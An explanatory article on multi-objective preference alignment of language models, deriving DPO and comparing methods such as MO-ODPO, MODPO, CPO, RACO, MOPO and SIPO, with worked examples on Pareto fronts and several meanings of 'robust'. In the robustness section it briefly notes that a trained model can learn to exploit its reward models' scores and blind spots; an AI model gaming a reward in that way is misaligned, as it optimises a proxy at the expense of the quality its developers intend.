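# Robust multi-objective preference alignment with online direct preference optimisation

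## Preference training, several objectives, and the meanings of "robust"

Multi-objective preference alignment trains a language model to give responses that people prefer when judging several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These qualities often conflict. For example, a very helpful answer to a question about poisons may be harmful, while a refusal avoids that harm but helps nobody. People also disagree about how much each quality should count, so researchers try to build a single steerable model, which lets users set the trade-off when they use it.

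Much of this work builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) extended it to several objectives in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Their algorithm, MO-ODPO, samples new responses from the model during training and labels them with weighted reward scores. "Robust" in their title has a weaker meaning than a newcomer might expect, and other groups use the word for quite different properties. Distinguishing these meanings requires understanding how DPO works, what a trade-off between objectives is, and what it means to train against a worst case.

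### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and produces a response $y$. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it produces exactly that response. (The letter comes from reinforcement learning, where a model that chooses actions goes by the name of "policy".)

To make a preference pair, developers sample two responses to the same prompt $x$ and ask a labeller which is better. The preferred response is $y_w$ and the other is $y_l$. A dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a list of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$. Developers like this format because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

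The usual statistical account of such labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

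Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes no probability, and the DPO derivation relies on this. Under the model, some labels will favour the lower-reward response even when every labeller is careful, so only errors beyond that expected disagreement count as harmful label noise. If 60% of labels favour one response, the fitted gap is $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, whether every labeller was slightly unsure or 60% firmly preferred one response and 40% firmly preferred the other. The second case is a good reason to keep several objectives separate.

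### From a reward to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first train a reward model $r(x,y)$ to predict the labels. They then use reinforcement learning to find a language model that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

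The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or repeat a few high-scoring answers.

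The observation behind DPO is that this problem has an exact solution on paper. Divide the objective by $-\beta$, so that maximising becomes minimising, and the quantity to minimise for each prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, which is the reference model with every response re-weighted by its reward:

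$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this definition, the quantity above equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best model is $\pi^*$.

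Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is the same for every response to a given prompt, and Bradley-Terry sees only gaps, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label in terms of the language model itself. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ by a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and call what is left of the reward $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

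$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta)\big], \qquad \Delta_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the preference pairs in the dataset, and $\Delta_\theta$ is the reward gap between winner and loser that the language model itself implies.

To see the cancellation in an example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference model gives each probability 0.5, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal model then gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Substituting these into $\Delta_\theta$ gives $0.5 \times \log(0.88/0.12) \approx 1$, which is the difference between the two rewards. The trained model therefore also serves as a reward model, and $\hat r_\theta$ is called its implicit reward.

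Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. This factor is near 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the factor could make the language model degenerate. However, the factor also gives mislabelled pairs a large effect on the update, because they look the same as pairs the model has got badly wrong.

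In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. These experiments used an offline procedure, which samples responses once, before training, and draws no new ones from the model as it changes.

### Several objectives and their trade-offs

Now let there be $K$ objectives, each with its own reward model $r_1, \dots, r_K$. A user's priorities take the form of objective weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Linear scalarisation turns the $K$ scores into one by taking the weighted sum

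$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

Everything above still holds when $r_w$ replaces $r$ in the KL-regularised objective, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues showed in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023). Each choice of weights has its own optimal model, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}$. The weights reflect the intended balance between objectives only if the scores share a scale. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 1, a 50/50 weighting in effect favours helpfulness, which is why Gupta and colleagues rescaled all their reward scores to lie roughly between 0 and 1.

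Consider five imaginary models, with average scores on two objectives and the weighted sums that follow from them. The weight on helpfulness comes first.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at (0.8, 0.2) | Sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Sum at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
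| E | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Model B beats D on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose D over B. A model is Pareto optimal if no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of score pairs that Pareto optimal models achieve, which here are the scores of A, B, C and E.

Depending on the weights, A, B or C has the highest weighted sum. E never does, because it beats A only when the weight on helpfulness is below 0.5 and beats B only when that weight is above 0.75. The standard complaint against linear scalarisation is that it can miss parts of the front in this way. But if we may also toss a coin to choose between A and B, the average scores are (0.8, 0.4). This is as helpful as E and less harmful, so E is no longer on the front and the weighted sums no longer miss anything on it.

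Language models produce random responses, and *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which weighted sums of the objectives reach the whole Pareto front. The KL-regularised reward objective meets these conditions, at least for an idealised model that can put any probability on any response, and when each objective includes the KL penalty. *ParetoHqD* (2025), which presents a method for offline multi-objective training, attributes the poor coverage of rival methods to their reliance on weighted sums (linear scalarisation). Both papers could be right, because the theorem in *SURF* concerns exact optima and real training runs stop well short of them.

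Even when every trade-off on the front can be reached by some choice of weights, evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced trade-offs. Gupta and colleagues drew their fronts from eleven weightings, with the first weight rising from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Among the five models above, those settings select C five times, B twice and A four times. Jiang and colleagues describe the weight as a dial that moves a point along the front at varying speed, so a small turn can move it a long way in one place and a large turn can hardly move it in another. A user who raises the weight on helpfulness from 70% to 80% may therefore notice no change.

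Researchers often use hypervolume to compare whole fronts with a single number. Each point on the front forms a box with a reference point worse than everything on the front, and the hypervolume is the area the boxes cover together (with three objectives, the volume). From the reference point (0, 0), the front A, B, C covers $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. Without the compromise model B, the area falls to 0.39. Hypervolume depends on the reference point, which *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) places slightly below the worst score that any compared method obtained on each objective. Its hypervolumes are therefore comparable with one another but not with those of another paper.

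Hypervolume also does not measure whether users get the point they asked for. Suppose a steerable model gives A's responses to users who put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, B's to undecided users, and C's to users who put 0.8 on harmlessness. Their weighted sums are 0.76, 0.65 and 0.78, with an average of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.65. If A and C are swapped, so that the control works backwards, the hypervolume stays at 0.55, but the average drops to 0.47 and the minimum to 0.34. Lee and colleagues therefore report the average and the minimum alongside hypervolume.

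### Training against a worst case

The DPO loss is an average over the training data, so a model can earn a low loss by doing well on common cases and badly on rare ones. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average over one distribution by the worst average over many. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

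$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big], \qquad \mathcal{P} = \{P : D(P, P_0) \le \rho\}.$$

Here $z$ is one training example (a prompt, two responses and a label), $\ell$ is the DPO loss on that example, and $P_0$ is the distribution that produced the training data. $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and the radius $\rho$ limits how far an imaginary adversary may move the distribution from $P_0$. When $\rho = 0$, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ contains only $P_0$ and the formula reduces to ordinary DPO.

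Suppose 70% of the training pairs come from one group of people and 30% from another. One model has a loss of 0.20 on the first group and 1.00 on the second, which is worse than the 0.69 it had before training; its average loss is 0.44. A second model has a loss of 0.45 on both groups. Ordinary training slightly favours the first model because its average is lower. If the adversary may raise the second group's share to 50%, the first model's average loss can rise to 0.60 while the second's stays at 0.45. Worst-case training therefore selects the second model, although its average loss on the original mixture is 0.01 higher. A larger ambiguity set protects against more changes in the mixture, but usually increases the loss on the original mixture further.

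Two methods can fit the formula but protect against different things, depending on what the adversary can change. Xu and colleagues let it alter the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Lee and colleagues keep the data fixed and let it choose the objective weights the model must perform well under, so $z$ is a set of weights and the loss is the negative of the weighted reward.

### Five claims under one word

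In the paper that gave MO-ODPO its name, "robust" is mostly a claim about **results across tasks and model sizes**. Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on two benchmarks, one for helpful and harmless dialogue and one for summarising Reddit posts, and with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. From the smaller model's results they concluded that the method is "sufficiently robust to apply to smaller models as well". That is worth knowing, but none of their experiments corrupts the labels or changes the users' preferences, and the reward models that drew the fronts were the ones used in training. (They acknowledged that a model can learn to exploit such scores, and added a comparison judged by a separate language model.)

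A method that performs consistently under the reward models used in training may not do so under others. Rewards-in-Context, a rival method, writes target reward values into the prompt and fine-tunes the model on matching responses. Its Pareto fronts were competitive in Gupta and colleagues' tests. But when Lee and colleagues ran the method themselves and re-scored its responses with reward models not used in training, its front collapsed.

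**Tolerance of label noise** is a different kind of robustness, in which the model should come out much the same even if some labels do not record the intended judgement. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that the prompts and responses are reliable, so its adversary may change only the label probabilities. Such a method can cope with careless labellers but may offer no protection when users start asking about new subjects.

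The type of noise also matters. In the experiments of *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, performed worse than plain DPO when 20% or more of the labels were systematically flipped to favour shorter responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise stresses that the performance of noise-tolerant methods depends heavily on their assumptions about the noise.

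**Tolerance of reward-model error** matters when a reward model labels the data, as in MO-ODPO. A tired human labeller makes scattered mistakes, and much of that error averages out with enough data. But a reward model that overrates long lists does so consistently, so training on its labels pushes the language model to produce more of them. One common defence is to combine several reward models. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), such ensembles help under distribution shift but still leave blind spots that a model can exploit, so robustness to distribution shift doesn't guarantee tolerance of reward-model error. Reward-model error can also affect how other kinds of robustness are measured. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tests tolerance of flipped labels partly with reward-model scores, and cautions that those scores are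 only a proxy for quality, particularly on unfamiliar responses.

With **tolerance of shifts in prompts or preferences**, the labels may be correct for the people who gave them, but the model now serves different people. Xu and colleagues describe a training population that mostly prefers one style of answer and a later population that prefers another. Their method trains one model to perform tolerably under a range of such changes. But it has no objective weights, so a user cannot ask for more or less caution, and the method does not try to perform well at the worst-served weights.

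The last meaning of "robust" is **good service at the worst-served objective weights**. Here the data and reward models stay the same, and the concern is which users the steerable model serves badly. A high average can hide poor results for some of them. Lee and colleagues compared five methods on a summarisation task that weighs summary quality against faithfulness to the original post. Panacea, which trains a steerable model on weights drawn from a fixed distribution, had both the highest average weighted reward, 0.670, and the lowest reward at its worst-served weights, −0.618. Bone Soups, which merges separately trained models, had an average only 0.025 lower, at 0.645, but its reward at its worst-served weights was more than 0.4 higher, at −0.184. The size of that gap may be peculiar to the task, since its two reward models score responses almost independently and leave little trade-off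 to steer.

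## Fitting several objectives into the DPO loss with a fixed dataset

DPO uses one label per pair, so a developer who has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness must decide how to use both. DPO loss weighting, the crudest option, computes the DPO loss on each set of labels and adds the two losses in proportion to the objective weights. DPO soups trains one model per objective and then averages the models' parameters. In general, neither method gives the optimal model for the weighted reward $r_w$. Zhou and colleagues proposed a loss that does, called MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation).

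### MODPO: labels for one objective, rewards for the other

Take two objectives, with weight $w$ on the first and $1-w$ on the second. (The subscript in $y_w$ still marks the preferred response.) The first objective comes with preference pairs, and the second with a reward model $r_2$ that developers train beforehand. As in ordinary DPO, the optimal model $\pi^*$ for the weighted reward satisfies

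$$w\, r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\, r_2(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Solving for the first objective's reward gives

$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{1}{w}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - (1-w)\, r_2(x,y)\right).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels depend only on the gap in $r_1$ between the two responses, so $Z(x)$ cancels again. Two abbreviations make the result readable:

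$$d = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad m = r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l).$$

Here $d$ is the log-ratio margin, which measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred response since training began, and $m$ is the second objective's reward margin on the same pair. The gap in $r_1$ is then $\frac{1}{w}(\beta d - (1-w)m)$. Replace $\pi^*$ by the trainable model, write $d_\theta$ for its log-ratio margin, and the MODPO loss is

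$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_1}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\big(\beta d_\theta - (1-w)\, m\big)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_1$ contains the first objective's pairs. At $w=1$ this is ordinary DPO. With more objectives, $(1-w)m$ becomes the weighted sum of all the other reward margins, so $K$ objectives need $K-1$ reward models.

Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and labellers judging helpfulness prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in $r_1$. The harmlessness model scores $y_w$ 2 lower than $y_l$, so $m=-2$. Training should make the logit (the quantity inside $\sigma$) equal to 1, which means $\beta d = w \times 1 + (1-w) \times (-2)$.

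| Weight on helpfulness | Logit before training | $\beta d$ after training | Odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 7.4 times |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.37 times |
| 0.2 | 8 | −1.40 | 0.06 times |
| 0.01 | 198 | −1.97 | 0.02 times |

When the weight $w$ is below two thirds, the model learns to favour $y_l$ even though most labels favour $y_w$. The margin $m$ makes this possible. At $w=0.5$ the logit starts at 2, which would match the labels if 88% of them favoured $y_w$. Only 73% do, so training lowers the odds of $y_w$.

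As $w$ approaches 0, the correct value of $\beta d$ approaches $m$. The helpfulness labels then hardly affect the optimum, but they still determine the path training takes to reach it. The slope of the logit with respect to $d$ is $\beta/w$, which grows without limit. At $w=0.01$, a label favouring $y_w$ has practically no effect on the untrained model, because its logit is already 198. A label favouring $y_l$ has up to 100 times the largest effect possible in ordinary DPO with the same $\beta$. Nearly all the early learning therefore comes from the 27% of labels that favour $y_l$. Even at the optimum, opposing labels produce large gradients that cancel only on average. The loss is undefined at $w=0$. If both objectives have preference pairs, it makes sense to train on the pairs for the objective with the larger weight.

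Putting the two objectives on a common scale is also harder here than with two reward models. The first objective has no explicit score, and its scale comes entirely from how often labellers disagree. If a reward model always labels the higher-scoring response as better, the implied gap is infinite and outweighs any finite $m$.

MODPO needs a separate model for each weight because $w$ is a constant in the loss, not an input to the network. The trained parameters encode one row of the table, so eleven weightings need eleven training runs, although all can share the same $r_2$. Each run takes about as much computation as ordinary DPO. In tests on safety dialogue and long-form question answering, Zhou and colleagues reported fronts that matched or beat those of multi-objective RLHF with about a third of the computation.

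DPO loss weighting gives a different result for the same pair. With a harmlessness reward gap of −2, harmlessness labellers would choose $y_w$ 12% of the time. At equal weights, loss weighting trains the model to match the average of the two objectives' percentages, about 43%, so $\beta d = -0.30$ instead of MODPO's −0.50. The difference grows with the size of the gap. If the harmlessness gap were −10, MODPO would give $\beta d = -4.5$, but loss weighting would give only −0.55, because a percentage cannot fall below zero. Loss weighting therefore limits how strongly one objective can count against a response, however bad the response is.

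### Stating targets in the prompt

One way to avoid a separate model for each weight is to put the user's wishes in the prompt. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, do this with tags that ask for a particular score, such as 5 out of 5 for harmlessness. Their method, CPO, first fine-tunes the model on responses whose prompts carry tags with the scores those responses received. It then runs DPO on pairs whose labels depend on the tags. Each response gets a total $R = \sum_i \omega_i g_i$, where

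$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\, |p_i - c_i| & \text{if the user has set a target } c_i \text{ for objective } i,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the response's score on objective $i$, and $\omega_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are fixed weights. The response with the higher total is the preferred one in the pair.

Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while B scores 2 and 5. With $\omega_i = 0.5$ for both objectives, $\lambda = 1$ and a harmlessness target of 5, A's total is $0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0.5$ and B's is 1, so B wins. With a target of 1, A wins by 2.5 to −1. The two labels do not contradict each other, because they belong to different prompts. Scores above the target are also penalised, so when a user asks for a harmlessness of 3, a response that scores 5 gets a lower total than an equally helpful one that scores 3.

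Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B this way and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 10. In their summary row, CPO scores 7.11 for helpfulness, 8.66 for honesty and 7.30 for harmlessness, against 5.99, 8.02 and 5.14 for DPO on the same data. But each of the three CPO scores comes from a different tag. With the tag for maximum harmlessness, helpfulness was 4.09, and with the tag for maximum helpfulness, harmlessness was 3.37, well below DPO's. CPO's average of 7.69 in the summary row therefore assumes that the user always knows which quality the next prompt will test. With a single tag throughout, the averages were 6.26, 6.71 and 5.92, while DPO averaged 6.38. The tags clearly steer the model, but these figures are weak evidence that they reduce the trade-off between the three qualities.

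### Combining the gradients of separate losses

The CPO and MODPO examples each contain a **preference conflict**, a pair on which two objectives favour different responses. Conflicts can make the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions, so that a step based on their weighted sum improves one objective and worsens the other. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead uses the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. A small enough step against that vector improves every objective, if any such step exists. However, MGDA does not use the user's weights, so the user cannot specify which trade-off training should reach.

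RACO, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keeps the weights. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$'s DPO loss and $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ their weighted sum. RACO builds on an existing rule, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which considers all directions within a distance $c\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$ and picks the one that most improves the least-improved objective. In practice this means finding the mixture $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$, with non-negative $p_i$ summing to 1, that minimises $G_p^\top g_0 + c\|g_0\|\|G_p\|$. RACO then caps each $p_i$ at the user's weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, and updates the model by

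$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G_p}{\|\tilde G_p\|}\right), \qquad \tilde G_p = \sum_i \tilde p_i\, g_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Consider a model with only two parameters, gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 1)$, weights 0.8 and 0.2, and $c = 0.8$. For a small step, the losses fall by these multiples of the learning rate:

| Update rule | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
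|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| MGDA | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| CAGrad | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RACO | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The weighted sum makes the second objective worse. CAGrad corrects this so strongly that a user who put 80% of the weight on the first objective gets equal progress on both. With the cap, both objectives improve and the first improves faster.

Chen and colleagues proved that any point RACO converges to is a critical point of the weighted loss, where its gradient is zero, and is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no small step improves every objective at once. The second property follows from the first when all weights are positive, because a step that improved every loss would also improve their weighted sum. So RACO can only converge to points that plain loss weighting could also converge to. Its advantage has to come from the path it takes during training, which matters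 because training a large network stops early and can end at many different critical points.

The path does seem to matter in the experiments. On about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as objectives, RACO had the outermost Pareto front for both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The baselines were DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, another offline method that needs no reward models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, only RACO also improved conciseness on the Llama model.

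The metric behind that result is the average of $\sigma(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x))$ over held-out pairs, where $y^+$ is the response the objective favours. About 60% of the pairs were conflicts, and on each of these the values for the two objectives add up to 1. Any rise in the sum of the two metrics must therefore come from the pairs on which quality and conciseness agree. RACO may simply be learning those pairs better, while the other methods' updates go towards fitting the conflicting pairs.

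The safety results, on the BeaverTails dataset, were more mixed. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, but at a weight of 0.2 its win rate was below half against some rivals, with a low of 43%. The instructions told GPT-5.1 to prioritise harmlessness, which favours models that are less helpful but more harmless.

### Setting lower bounds instead of weights

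Weights are hard to interpret, and few users could say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" should look like in a response. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, therefore choose a primary objective and set lower bounds on the others. With two objectives, their method MOPO solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[q(y \succ y')\big] \ge b.$$

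Here $y$ comes from the trained model and $y'$ from a fixed comparison model. $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that $y$ wins on the primary and secondary objectives, and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. A bound of $b=0.7$ on harmlessness means the trained model should win at least 70% of harmlessness comparisons.

The algorithm attaches a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the bound, raises it while the model falls short, and lowers it when there is room to spare. For a given $\lambda$, the best model is the reference model with each response re-weighted in proportion to

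$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[p(y \succ y') + \lambda\, q(y \succ y')\big]\right).$$

MOPO trains the language model to imitate reference responses, each weighted by this factor. Because a finite dataset may overstate $q$, the method also re-weights the data adversarially within a KL limit and requires the resulting pessimistic estimate to meet the bound. This is the kind of worst-case training described earlier, applied only to the constraint.

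Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on five models and four pairs of objectives. The baselines included MODPO and PARM, a method that takes the user's weights for the objectives at the time of use. On Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM and 0.35 and 0.33 for MODPO. PARM did better in other tests. On Mistral-7B, for instance, it scored 0.48 for helpfulness to MOPO's 0.45, with equal harmlessness. With humour as a third objective, MOPO led on helpfulness and humour but scored lower than PARM on harmlessness, 0.17 to 0.23.

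Good values of the bound $b$ are unknown in advance, so the practical version of the algorithm periodically resets $b$ to a fraction of what an earlier version of the model achieved, and also replaces the reference model. This loses some of the appeal of stating a bound, because the developer must choose the fraction, which is no easier to interpret than a weight.

### Whether conflicting pairs do harm

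Objectives conflict more often in some datasets than in others. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted on 54% of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for several qualities, the share was 12% with three objectives and 18% with five. To see how conflicts affect training, they drew equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted, and trained models on them with MODPO and DPO soups.

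The fronts moved inwards as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, the front from DPO soups came close to the performance of the model before preference training, because the method averages two models trained in opposite directions on nine out of ten pairs. But fewer conflicts narrowed the range of trade-offs users could reach by changing the weights.

The weighted loss suggests why both things happen. On a conflicting pair, if the first objective's loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, with $u = \beta d$, the second's is $-\log\sigma(-u)$. These are not quite the exact negatives that Li and colleagues describe, and their weighted sum has a minimum at $\sigma(u) = w$, where $w$ is the first objective's weight. So a weight of 0.8 trains the model towards an 80% preference for the first objective's favourite. On a pair where the objectives agree, the two losses are identical and the weight has no effect.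 Agreeing pairs can improve both objectives, but this method learns the trade-off between them entirely from conflicting pairs. The dependence on conflicts is even starker in DPO soups, where without them the two models train on identical labels and differ only by chance.

Li and colleagues therefore look for a third response that beats both originals on every objective, rather than simply discarding the conflicting pairs. Their method, SIPO, trains one DPO model per objective, samples new responses from weighted combinations of these models, and has the combined models criticise and rewrite each one. SIPO keeps a new response only if the models' implicit rewards place it above both originals on every objective and on several weighted mixtures. It then fine-tunes the models on pairs in which the new response beats each original. On BeaverTails, this raised the helpfulness and harmlessness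 rewards by an average of 2.1 and 3.0 over the baselines. Because the same models write and score the responses, the filter can miss a flaw that the models share.

A later experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address the cost of labels. Their method, OGC-DPO, generates new pairs in each of six rounds and selects 300 combinations of a pair and an objective for labelling. It favours combinations where an estimate of the objective's preference differs most from the model's own, and where the resulting update would differ from earlier ones. When they excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget to label agreeing ones, the average reward fell in all nine settings (three models on three datasets). The drop was largest for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset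 of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and small on the other two datasets.

They explain this with an inequality. Suppose one objective favours a response with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3. Whatever probability the model assigns, it differs from at least one of these by 0.25 or more, so a conflicting pair always has a label that would change the model. That change may not be an improvement, however. If the model's probability is 0.55 and labels for both objectives have equal weight, the expected updates cancel exactly.

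The two studies do not disagree about discarding every conflict, although Vu and colleagues group the earlier work with methods that treat all conflicts as harmful. Their results on average reward are in tension, since it fell with more conflicts in one study and with fewer in the other. At least on a first reading, a developer who wants one balanced model would draw opposite conclusions from them.

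The most likely explanation is that the two experiments changed different things. Li and colleagues varied the share of conflicts in random subsets of a fixed dataset, where every pair had a label for every objective. Vu and colleagues removed conflicts from a set that their method had chosen as informative, and replaced them with pairs the method would otherwise have ranked lower. OGC-DPO can also request a label for only one objective on a conflicting pair, in which case the model never receives the contradictory label. It trains with RACO's gradient rule, which limits the damage when gradients oppose each other. Removing conflicts from a randomly chosen set of labels, with the same training rule, would show how much of the loss is due to conflict itself.

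As a baseline, Agnihotri and colleagues ran DPO only on pairs where both objectives agreed, and compared it with MODPO at its best weights. In their reported averages, MODPO was better on both objectives in 13 of 20 comparisons, but many of the gaps were within the variation between runs. With three objectives, the model trained on agreeing pairs beat MODPO on all three. Dropping conflicting pairs from a fixed dataset may therefore do little harm if a developer wants a single balanced model, but it is a bad idea for a steerable model, because those pairs show how the objectives differ.

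### What weighted sums can miss

Agnihotri and colleagues' more basic objection to MODPO and its relatives is that collapsing the objectives into one score hides parts of the Pareto front. But weighted sums miss only points like model E's in the earlier table, which lie where the front bends inwards.

For a language model free to put any probability on any response, the front has no dents, because the coin toss that ruled out model E works for any two models. The average reward on objective $k$ is

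$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_k(x,y)\Big],$$

which is linear in the probabilities, so choosing at random between two models gives a point on the straight line between their rewards. The attainable reward vectors therefore form a convex set, and every Pareto optimal point of a convex set maximises some weighted sum with non-negative weights. The KL penalty is convex in the probabilities, so subtracting it from each objective adds no dents.

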